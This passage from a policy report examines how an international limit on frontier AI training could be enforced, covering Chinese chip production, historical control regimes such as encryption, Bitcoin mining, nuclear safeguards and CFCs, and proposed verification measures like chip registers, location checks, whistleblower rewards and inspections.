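Smuggling matters less if China can make enough chips itself. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The longer version of their report, from Epoch AI, puts Huawei's output at 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's at 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei will still add more compute in one year than smugglers probably brought into China in the previous two.

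Huawei still depends on foreign parts. When engineers took apart the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, they found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. About a third of the chips Huawei will make in 2026 will use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China produced that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

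Controls on lithography machines have had a more lasting effect. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's newer logic dies, can't buy the most advanced machines and packs transistors about half as densely as TSMC. Epoch doesn't expect China to build its own advanced machines until after 2030. Smugglers can carry chips in ordinary freight, but an extreme ultraviolet machine is about the size of a bus and requires regular support from its maker. These machines would probably be the easiest part of the supply chain for an authority to control.

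Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and used the amount of heat these could remove to estimate how many chips the buildings could power. Coloured blurs in some of the images showed that the fans were turning. They estimated that the site had 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7% of Colossus 2's total, but Epoch's latest figure for Colossus 2 is higher, which brings the share closer to 5.5%. Epoch AI, in *Huawei Horinger*, expects the site to reach 141,000 in early 2028, when the largest American site may have 3.7 million.

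But 81,000 H100-equivalents are enough for a very large training run. At 40% utilization, they would perform 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. At 20%, which may be more realistic with Huawei's less mature software, they would perform 1.4 × 10^26, still above California's threshold. Although China is far behind in total compute, it could already break a worldwide limit on training without importing another chip.

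Until recently, Chinese developers rarely trained models on Chinese chips. CNAS found that only 2 of the 22 notable models with known hardware that were developed entirely in China by early 2025 had been trained on them. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

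Chinese developers' use of domestic chips is growing, though. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese developers could continue large-scale training even if every foreign supplier cut them off.

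### A rival or a partner

These records come from a period when the United States and its allies were trying to keep chips from China, which wanted them. China never agreed to the controls, and selling the banned chips there is legal, so merchants can advertise them openly. If China joined an agreement to limit AI training, its police could shut down that market and its officials could help foreign inspectors count the chips in its data centres. Private smuggling would then probably fall well below its 2024 and 2025 levels.

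Cheating by a member government, including China's, would be harder to stop, and a government with its own chip factories wouldn't need smugglers. Export controls provide little evidence about how often inspectors would catch such cheating, because they have never given anyone the right to inspect China's data centres.

The two kinds of control also need different levels of success. An export control can achieve its purpose despite a lot of smuggling, because even if a third of China's compute is smuggled, China still has far less than the United States. But a few thousand missing chips can be enough to defeat a ban on dangerous training if the threshold is low enough.

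An agreement would also have to deal with the chips that smugglers have already delivered. Barnett notes that these often lack the sales and financial records officials would normally use to trace them. China's government is in the best position to find them, but it might prefer to keep some in reserve.

Delay could also make the supply chain harder to control. Export controls give China a strong reason to build its own memory factories and lithography machines. For now, an authority could track most new compute with the help of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. If China succeeds in the 2030s, the authority would also need access to Chinese factories.

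## Earlier technologies controlled across borders

Governments have tried to control other technologies across borders, with mixed results. American limits on exporting encryption collapsed in the 1990s. After China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, some miners moved abroad and others kept mining in secret. International limits on nuclear weapons and on gases that destroy the ozone layer have mostly held, although some states and companies evaded them for years.

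### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Early in the Cold War, hardly anyone outside armies and spy agencies used it, and the United States classed it as a munition. Exporters needed approval for each product and customer, and getting it could take months.

Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain how these rules also weakened encryption inside the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a stronger version for Americans cost the company extra, and foreign customers could then see that theirs was worse. Companies therefore tended to sell the weak version everywhere, much as Apple put the charging socket required by the EU on all its new iPhones.

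In 1992 the government offered faster approval for some products with keys of at most 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could crack a 40-bit key in a month or so. Like a compute threshold, the limit was a fixed number in a field where computers kept getting faster. The government raised it to 56 bits in 1998, but by then users around the world wanted 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 (2^16) times as long to guess as a 40-bit key.

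In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case without explanation. MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that was easy to scan. The government didn't dispute that the constitutional right to free speech protected the book, so a foreigner could buy it, scan it and rebuild the program. The Supreme Court never decided whether the same right covers code in electronic form, and it is just as unclear whether that right would cover model weights.

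Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption, and the foreign products were on average about as good as American ones. The German company Brokat won half the European market for internet banking software after offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. The count also doesn't show how many people used the products, and an American government study in 1996 had found that American software still dominated world markets.

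In September 1999 the US government decided to give up most of its controls on encryption exports. Under rules published on 14 January 2000, companies could export most mass-market products after a single review, whatever the key length, and people who published open-source encryption only had to notify officials. The government kept its power to review sales to foreign governments and armed forces, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). Diffie and Landau attribute the change mainly to the internet, which created a huge demand for encryption. Open-source software made the rules harder to enforce, because scattered volunteers wrote it and no manufacturer was responsible for it.

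The export controls on encryption had some success. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, say they worked for forty of their fifty years. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks they very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but that determined users, perhaps the ones intelligence agencies worried about most, could still get it. The controls also did lasting damage, because some standards kept an option for weak, exportable encryption. In 2023 researchers were still finding security flaws linked to this practice in radios that emergency services use.

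Model weights are like PGP in that anyone with a copy can make another. But Zimmermann could write PGP by combining known techniques, and foreign programmers needed only skill and a computer to match it, whereas nobody can produce a frontier base model that way. The encryption case is therefore a good guide to what happens once developers publish a model, but it is of little use for judging whether governments can limit large training runs.

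### Bitcoin mining

In June 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, so miners there faced a ban on their main work, unlike the AI companies that moved or threatened to leave. Miners run computers that make enormous numbers of guesses for a chance to earn new coins. The total guessing speed of all miners is called the hashrate and is usually measured in exahashes per second, where one exahash is a billion billion guesses. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance tracked mining after the ban using data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their earnings.

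| Share of the world's hashrate | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46.0% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

The figures for the first two dates come from Rauchs's *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (2021), and the others come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). China's share had already fallen a long way before the ban, so the ban didn't cause all the growth elsewhere.

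Much of the migration was real and fast. The world's hashrate dropped to 57 exahashes per second on 27 June 2021, recovered to 194 by 21 December and reached a record 248 in February 2022. American capacity rose from 26 exahashes per second in June to 71 in January. Many miners were used to moving, because they shifted their machines each year from Xinjiang to Sichuan, where hydropower is cheap in the rainy season.

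But many machines never left China. The country's reported hashrate was zero in July and August, then 30 exahashes in September, or 22.3% of the world total. Miners could hardly have found or built hidden sites on that scale in a month. The Centre thinks it more likely that many had kept working through the summer, using foreign proxy servers to disguise their location, and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. If those 30 exahashes were already running in August, about a quarter of the network was in China that month, and the August figures for other countries overstate how much mining had moved abroad.

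The Centre's figures give a rough estimate that China still had nearly 60% as much mining seven months after the ban as before it. China had about 40 exahashes in January 2022, compared with about 69 in April 2021. The second figure assumes that the whole network was about as large that April as in January 2021 (149 exahashes). The true percentage could be higher if some miners were still posing as foreigners. Rauchs also notes that the pools in the earlier data covered only about 37% of the network.

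The miners who stayed used off-grid electricity and spread their machines over many small sites. Some of those who left faced new restrictions in Kazakhstan, which raised taxes on mining and began to crack down on unregistered miners after power cuts in late 2021. The ban may also have increased Bitcoin's global environmental damage, according to research that the Centre cites.

This evidence is worrying for anyone who wants to limit AI training in one country or find small groups of chips. It applies less well to a frontier developer. A mining machine works alone and needs only electricity and a slow internet connection, but chips that train a model must keep exchanging results. Miners could also move to countries where their work was legal, which would be much harder under a worldwide limit. We also don't know how hard Chinese officials looked for the machines, and they might search more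 thoroughly for something they thought could kill people.

### Nuclear weapons

President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever had them, according to Vermeer, and one, South Africa, gave them up. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check that these countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, under a system known as safeguards.

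For two decades the inspectors concentrated on material and sites that governments declared. Iraq took advantage of this by secretly enriching uranium elsewhere. The IAEA uncovered the programme only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council had demanded unrestricted access. Even then, according to the IAEA, the inspectors depended on leads from national governments, because the agency had no hard information of its own about secret sites.

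According to PNNL, an American government laboratory, Iraq's nuclear programme and later trouble in North Korea led the International Atomic Energy Agency to look for undeclared work as well. The new rules, called the Additional Protocol, were not agreed until May 1997. They give inspectors more information and wider access, but each state chooses whether to accept them. By December 2021, 138 states had put them into effect, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

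The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan evaded controls by selling nuclear technology through a private network, which Reuters reported was active in 12 countries. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023) describes how Khan supplied Iran and North Korea before agreeing to sell Libya a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The plant needed about a million parts, many of which came from a factory in Malaysia. In October 2003 American and Italian officials removed five containers of these parts from the ship *BBC China*, and two months later Libya renounced its weapons programme.

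According to an IAEA report described by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the network also passed on much of its material in electronic form, so investigators couldn't know how many people had copies. But designs alone didn't produce a bomb. Libya lacked the experts to use what it bought and barely unpacked much of the equipment. Iran received drawings and samples in the late 1980s and went on to develop at least ten models of centrifuge. That work took a large state programme many years. Analysts still disagree about how much Khan's help mattered. In 2007 the analyst Mark Fitzpatrick thought Libya could have had a bomb by then.

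Washington and Moscow have also inspected each other's weapons. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, they destroyed 2,692 ground-launched missiles in three years. By June 1994, American inspectors had made 749 inspections and Soviet and Russian inspectors 554, according to the Federation of American Scientists. START I, the next major treaty, allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year (Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*). New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed 18. In ten of these, inspectors could pick a missile at an active base and count its warheads.

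These inspections lasted only as long as both governments wanted them. The two sides paused them during the Covid pandemic. Russia refused to restart them in 2022 and suspended the treaty in February 2023. NTI's *The End of New START* reports that the United States detected no Russian breakout from the treaty's main limits, but couldn't confirm without inspections that Russia was keeping to 1,550 deployed warheads. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor (Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

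Rivals can evidently let each other into some of their most secret sites, which is encouraging for supporters of inspections at data centres. Nuclear controls also depend heavily on the scarcity of weapons material. Soviet spies stole secrets from the wartime American bomb project, but few countries have managed to make enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium for a weapon.

### Gases that damage the ozone layer

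The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Its drafters wanted to prevent factories from moving to countries that hadn't signed. From 1990, members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from any country outside the treaty, according to UNEP's *Article 4*. The original article also provided for a ban on importing products that contained them. A country that stayed out would have lost many customers. These trade limits helped attract members, and every UN member state eventually joined, so producers had no country outside the treaty to move to.

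People smuggled CFCs anyway, because some equipment still needed them and developing countries could keep making them for longer than rich ones. One American prosecutor said that importers got a better return on smuggled CFCs than on cocaine. The illegal trade slowed the phase-out but didn't prevent it, because companies had developed substitutes and the market for CFCs was shrinking.

A more serious violation came after the treaty banned almost all CFC production worldwide in 2010. NOAA (2021), the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, reports that emissions of CFC-11, one of these gases, rose from about 56,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to about 70,000 in 2014–2017. Leaks from old foam and refrigeration equipment should have been declining, so somebody was probably making more CFC-11.

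Scientists found the main source by measuring air. Measurements at thirteen remote stations around the world showed the global increase, while one station in South Korea and another in Japan detected plumes of polluted air. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used weather data to trace the plumes to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions there had roughly doubled, accounting for about half the global rise. The researchers couldn't locate the rest because large parts of the world had no suitable station.

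China cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about 52,000 tonnes, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case*. The damage to the ozone layer was probably small. But scientists didn't announce the discovery until 2018, although signs of a problem had been in the data since 2013. Foam made with the illegal gas will keep leaking it for years. In 2025 the campaign group EIA said there were still legitimate questions about whether the treaty's institutions were fit for purpose.

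Monitoring worked because CFC-11 escapes into air that everyone shares, and a government can't stop foreign scientists from measuring it. AI training uses electricity and gives off heat only at the site, and many harmless activities do the same. The offenders in China also had little to gain beyond cheaper foam, so their government had no strong reason to protect them. It might protect the country's leading AI laboratory if that were the offender.

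### Where AI fits

AI belongs in two places in this comparison, because training a frontier model and copying its weights are such different activities.

| Technology | Ease of copying | Physical bottleneck | Detectability | Gain from breaking the rule | Penalties on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | Very easy | None | Very low | Security, and sales to customers who want it | None |
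| Bitcoin mining | Easy with the right machines | Mining machines and cheap electricity | High for large sites, low for small ones | Immediate income | None |
| Nuclear weapons | Designs are easy to copy, bombs are not | Enriched uranium or plutonium | High at declared sites, much lower elsewhere | Very large for some states | Export controls, sanctions, sometimes force |
| CFCs | Requires a chemical plant | Plants and raw materials | High, but it took years | Modest profits | Trade bans |
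| AI training | Methods are easy to copy, large clusters are not | Advanced chips and electricity | High for large sites, low for small ones | Possibly very large | American chip export controls, but no treaty |
| AI weights | Very easy | Storage, and a few chips to run them | Very low | A working model without the cost of training | None |

Frontier training is most like nuclear weapons in having a bottleneck and in what a state might gain by evading controls. Model weights are most like encryption software, and dispersed training is more like Bitcoin mining.

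The nuclear comparison has attracted the most criticism. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that governments don't agree on its dangers the way they agreed on the bomb's after Hiroshima. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

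The most important of these objections is that AI chips have many lawful uses. Weapons-grade uranium has very few civilian uses, so an inspector who finds an undeclared stock has strong evidence of a violation. Since 2010, a plant making new CFC-11 has been almost as incriminating. An inspector who finds 10,000 AI chips has learned very little, because the chips may be used to answer customers' questions or design medicines. American officials had the same difficulty when they tried to separate military from civilian encryption products by strength, because encryption strong enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer could also protect a top-secret message.

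An AI authority would therefore have to check what the chips were doing as well as count them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, thinks nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem, since they also had to account for dual-use items across whole countries without exposing secrets. By Hatz's account, Baker considers it manageable if governments concentrate on hardware and prepare the methods early. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is less hopeful, because arms inspectors rely on physical measurements and no comparable test can reveal in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Both could be right, since inspectors might verify a limit on the size of training runs without being able to tell which models are dangerous.

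Inspectors of AI would also have much less time. Khan traded for well over a decade before the *BBC China* seizure, and five years passed between the first signs of illegal CFC-11 and the announcement. A developer evading controls could finish a large training run in about 100 days if it had enough chips.

The other major objection is that software can be copied freely. This applies to model weights, for which Hatz finds no direct nuclear parallel. The electronic designs that Khan's network sold come closest, but a buyer still had to build centrifuges and run them for years. Someone who copies a model's weights already has the finished product, and even nearly perfect chip inspections would not prevent the copying.

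Hatz replies that even a loose comparison can be useful, because it can show that a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software. Vermeer takes a similar view and would match the method of control to the kind of AI. Something like the nuclear regime might suit systems that are very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easily accessible, Vermeer prefers the model of genetic engineering, where scientists themselves agreed in the 1970s to pause some experiments until they had safety rules. That pause held, but scientific norms don't stop everyone either. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies in defiance of national rules.

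The trade limits in the Montreal Protocol may be the easiest part of these regimes to adapt to AI. Hatz describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", in which member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict the supply of chips to countries that stayed out. This would penalise countries that sheltered frontier training, but not people who copied weights. It would also need the support of countries that make chips or soon could, and the early nuclear talks show that such support can be hard to win. The United States alone had the bomb when it proposed international control in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

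## Ways to detect and prevent evasion

To catch evaders, a central authority would have to check that declared chips do only what their owners say, and that nobody has a large stock of undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem this way. Dispersal makes undeclared chips harder to find, and relocation puts chips and researchers where inspectors may have no right to go. Open-weight models weaken both checks, because people can run them on very few chips.

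### Finding dispersed chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would first require each member state, within 120 days, to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility and list the chips by type, number and location. States would then have to update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. To find undeclared clusters, officials could study sales records and electricity use, or question technicians who build data centres.

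A register can include chips already sold, but officials would have to find them, and smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Officials would therefore have to rely on paperwork and informants to enforce a 16-chip limit. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility.

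A chip could also help confirm its location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies after t seconds can be at most ct/2 kilometres away, where c is about 300,000 kilometres a second. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a server in Singapore would wait at least 30 milliseconds for a reply from a chip in Beijing. A faster reply proves that the chip isn't in Beijing, but a slower one proves little because ordinary network delays could explain it.

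Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers could check chips' locations for less than $1 million over several years. But Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted a chip's key could fake its location, for instance by answering from a computer near the server. An owner could also disconnect the chip. Rahman expects the authorities to notice if many chips stopped responding at once, and Barnett would require new chips to stop working unless they can confirm their location. Many chips already in use lack the firmware for such checks, so evaders could use old ones for as long as they last.

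A stricter design would require each chip to have a licence that the authority renews periodically. In a RAND proposal that Ansari describes, a chip slows to 1% of its normal speed when its licence runs out. This would give whoever issues the licences power over computers in other countries, which many governments would find unacceptable. The system could require several governments to agree before anyone disables a chip, but nobody has worked out the details.

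Rahman, a colleague of Scher's and Barnett's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found a loophole in the treaty's definition of a cluster, which originally measured only computing speed. The definition counted separate groups of chips as one cluster if they worked together over a network, so dispersed training was already illegal. But as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out, an evader caught with one small group could deny that it was part of a larger cluster.

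The loophole concerned older chips with a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty Nvidia A100s are about as fast as 16 H100s, but they have 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280, so each site can train a larger model. The treaty's current draft also requires registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes, so an evader could keep only 16 A100s in an unregistered cluster, which would be about as fast as five H100s.

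In Rahman's simulation, the memory limit cuts the largest model that fits at one unregistered site from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. The evader needs about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about 50% more. Since the hardware for that run would have cost about $31 million without the limit, the extra cost might not stop a rich company or a state. The extra sites help enforcement more, because each one gives officials another chance to discover the operation.

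Whistleblowing becomes more likely as the number of sites grows. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes between 10 and 30% of the resulting penalty, and Rahman reports that the Senate has passed a bill offering similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. The draft treaty would add asylum for whistleblowers and their families. These measures require no new hardware, so they would work on chips already sold.

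Suppose each site needs two workers, and each worker has an independent 1% chance of reporting the operation in a year. Rahman's cheapest simulated run needs two sites to reach 10^24 FLOP, 34 to reach 10^25 and about 4,700 to reach 10^26. The chance that nobody reports the operation within a year is then 96% at 10^24 FLOP, about 50% at 10^25 and practically zero at 10^26. Real workers may not know what the machines are for, and a government could threaten their families, so a state would probably keep the secret longer than these figures suggest.

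A tip could lead to a short-notice inspection. Under the draft treaty, a member would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Rahman advises inspectors to visit all the suspected sites in a network at the same time, because training that uses the newest methods can continue after some sites drop out.

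The draft has a serious gap because every inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each country's intelligence agencies could still watch the other country, but they couldn't demand to enter a building.

Rahman rates six measures by how well they would work if governments adopted them, and by the burden on people who aren't evading anything.

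| Measure | Against non-state evaders | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
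| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

Slow connections would greatly hinder an evader. At 10 megabits a second, the hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $2.8 billion, roughly 90 times as much as at 100 megabits. But to impose such speeds, a government would have to slow everyone's internet, and an evader who had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on each site could easily pay for a better connection. Monitoring traffic would achieve even less. Each site needs less than 40 megabits a second, which is below the average American upload speed of 57. The traffic is encrypted, and the evader could vary its pattern or route it through other countries.

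Ordinary financial investigation may work better. Banks already look for customers who split up deposits to avoid reporting rules, and officials could likewise look for companies that split up chip purchases. Rahman concedes that no single measure would defeat a determined state but thinks a combination could expose one. These are one researcher's judgements, and nobody has tried the measures on a real evader.

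### Checking what declared chips do

Inspectors also have to distinguish forbidden training from ordinary use. Baker and colleagues drew on published research and 18 interviews with experts to describe six layers of verification, which the table summarises.

| Layer | How it works | Use on chips already sold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a trustworthy record of what it runs | Partial: insecure chips may need replacing | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that rivals may not trust |
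| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Yes, but the strongest versions need new hardware around the chips | Technical and security problems |
| Sensors | Meters estimate how much work the chips did, and inspectors repeat part of the declared work | Yes | Needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in confidence | Yes | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
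| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Yes | People may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | Governments use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Yes | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance by itself once fully built. Governments could start whistleblower programmes and interviews with little preparation. Evaders could probably get around the chip and sensor layers until engineers have made substantial progress on them. Baker and colleagues consider only operations that use thousands of chips for several months. The draft treaty would ban runs that a few hundred chips could finish in 100 days, so its inspectors would need more sensitive methods.

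Inspectors can use the sensor layer to estimate from a cluster's electricity use how much computing it did, then compare that with the work the owner declares. In a month, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their full speed perform about 10^26 FLOP. If inspectors accounted for 95% of this, the remaining 5% would still be about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the amount at which the draft treaty bans training. The comparison therefore has to be more precise for larger data centres.

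Owners may refuse to show inspectors their models and customer data. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest a way to check these without revealing them. While the owner's chips run, a device records a cryptographic commitment, which is a short code calculated from the data that doesn't reveal their contents. Later the owner loads the same data into a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together. A program there confirms that the data match the code, tests whether the work obeyed the rules and reports only the result.

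Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, even though they assume that dispersed training works almost as well as centralised training. They are much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, where they expect verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited". Scher is a co-author, so their optimism isn't fully independent of MIRI's.

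Ansari also finds that the methods a treaty most needs are the least ready. Governments could already use several of 20 hardware-related methods, including cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring and physical inspection. In one set of tests, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on users who disguise their work. Chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. If work began now, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

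Devices outside the chip should be ready sooner, but estimates vary. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install them in as little as several months. Scher and Thiergart expect one type, a secure processor attached to existing chips, to take less than two years to design and test. Ansari cites a warning that strong protection against physical tampering could take several years. The estimates differ partly because a device that stops a company from cheating may not stop a state with its own chip laboratory.

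Scher and Thiergart also favour a simpler method for chips that are only supposed to run existing models. Inspectors could give a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another but only a very slow link to the outside. The link could carry the models' written answers but not the updates that sites exchange during training. On their own, 128 H100s would need more than seven months to perform 10^24 FLOP. Unlike a cap on home internet, this limit would affect only data centres that inspectors can visit. Ansari reports doubts about the limit's long-term value, because researchers keep reducing the amount of data that training must exchange.

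If none of these methods satisfied the inspectors, the draft treaty would require owners to switch off their chips until a better method was available. This would work on any chip, but businesses and hospitals would lose the AI services that depended on those chips.

Secret military sites are a harder problem because a government may not want foreigners inside them, but its rivals can't otherwise rule out forbidden training there. The draft treaty would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from other secret equipment. They also suggest research into data centres in shipping containers, which armed forces could move to undisclosed places while monitoring continued. Milder checks at some sites might persuade more governments to join, but would also make those sites more attractive places to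 cheat.

A government might refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest presuming that it has something to hide, as nuclear inspectors may. This would stop a government from benefiting from obstructing inspections, but other governments would still have to decide how to respond.

### Making relocation less useful

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that an international organisation certify jurisdictions instead of individual companies. It would check whether each country's regulators enforced agreed minimum standards. Member states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. A company that moved to an uncertified country would lose customers and suppliers in member states, so the host government would have a reason to regulate it properly.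 Similar bodies already assess how well governments oversee aviation and fight money laundering.

The import ban would be hard to enforce because customs officers can't tell whether an engineer used AI to design a pump. It also wouldn't affect a developer with nothing to sell abroad. The chip ban would affect such a developer too, and officials could enforce it at a few factories.

Scher and colleagues rely mainly on denying chips to countries outside their draft treaty. Members would normally refuse to sell these countries AI chips or the machines that make them. Members could also stop them from renting chips or using AI models in member countries. Even members would need special permission to buy chipmaking machines, because a country could otherwise join, build chip factories and then leave. AI chips usually stay in use for only a few years, so a non-member without chip factories would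 gradually lose computing power. In the meantime, it could train models on the chips it already had.

If denying chips didn't stop the work, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, and then take stronger measures to disrupt it. Barnett says these might include military force in extreme cases. The threat of force is most believable against a weak country. An attack on a data centre in the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers, and an attack based on faulty intelligence might destroy a hospital's computers.

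Barnett argues that leaders frightened enough to stop their own AI development would also be frightened enough to punish others. This is plausible for sanctions but less so for war, since a leader might accept slower economic growth and still refuse to risk a nuclear exchange. Scher and colleagues add that putting chips in a few declared places would make them easier to disable, which should discourage cheating. But it might also make governments less willing to declare their chips.

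Controls on chips don't stop researchers from emigrating with what they know. The draft treaty would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It would also ban work on more efficient AI chips and on dispersed training that could escape monitoring. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. But they argue that without a ban, training would keep getting cheaper until officials had to worry about home computers.

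American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Treaty members would also have to stop their residents from funding, teaching or hosting banned research abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading companies have roughly 5,000 researchers, and cite the head of an Amazon laboratory who would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a large budget. Officials could track so few people, but a state outside the treaty would need to recruit only a few of them.

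Paying AI researchers may keep more of them at home than threatening them would. In 1994 governments set up the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills. Neither payments nor interviews would help much if AI systems could do the research themselves, because a laboratory could then make progress with very few people. Barnett notes that companies are racing to build such systems.

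Registers of researchers and chips would also be useful to an oppressive government. Scher and colleagues accept this but think unrestricted development is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Baker and colleagues would reduce the risk of abuse by monitoring only large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The draft treaty's limits on research and small clusters go well beyond large-scale computing, so they would need stronger safeguards.

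### Controlling models after release

A register of large clusters wouldn't stop anyone from using a released model. The leading open-weight models are about a terabyte, so they fit in the memory of 16 H100s, a cluster that wouldn't have to be registered under the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues accept this. For published models, their treaty would limit only further training.

Even that limit would be hard to enforce. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining, according to research that Ansari cites. One percent of Kimi K2.5's pretraining compute would be 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The draft treaty requires approval for a run of that size, but 16 unregistered H100s could finish it in about six weeks at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

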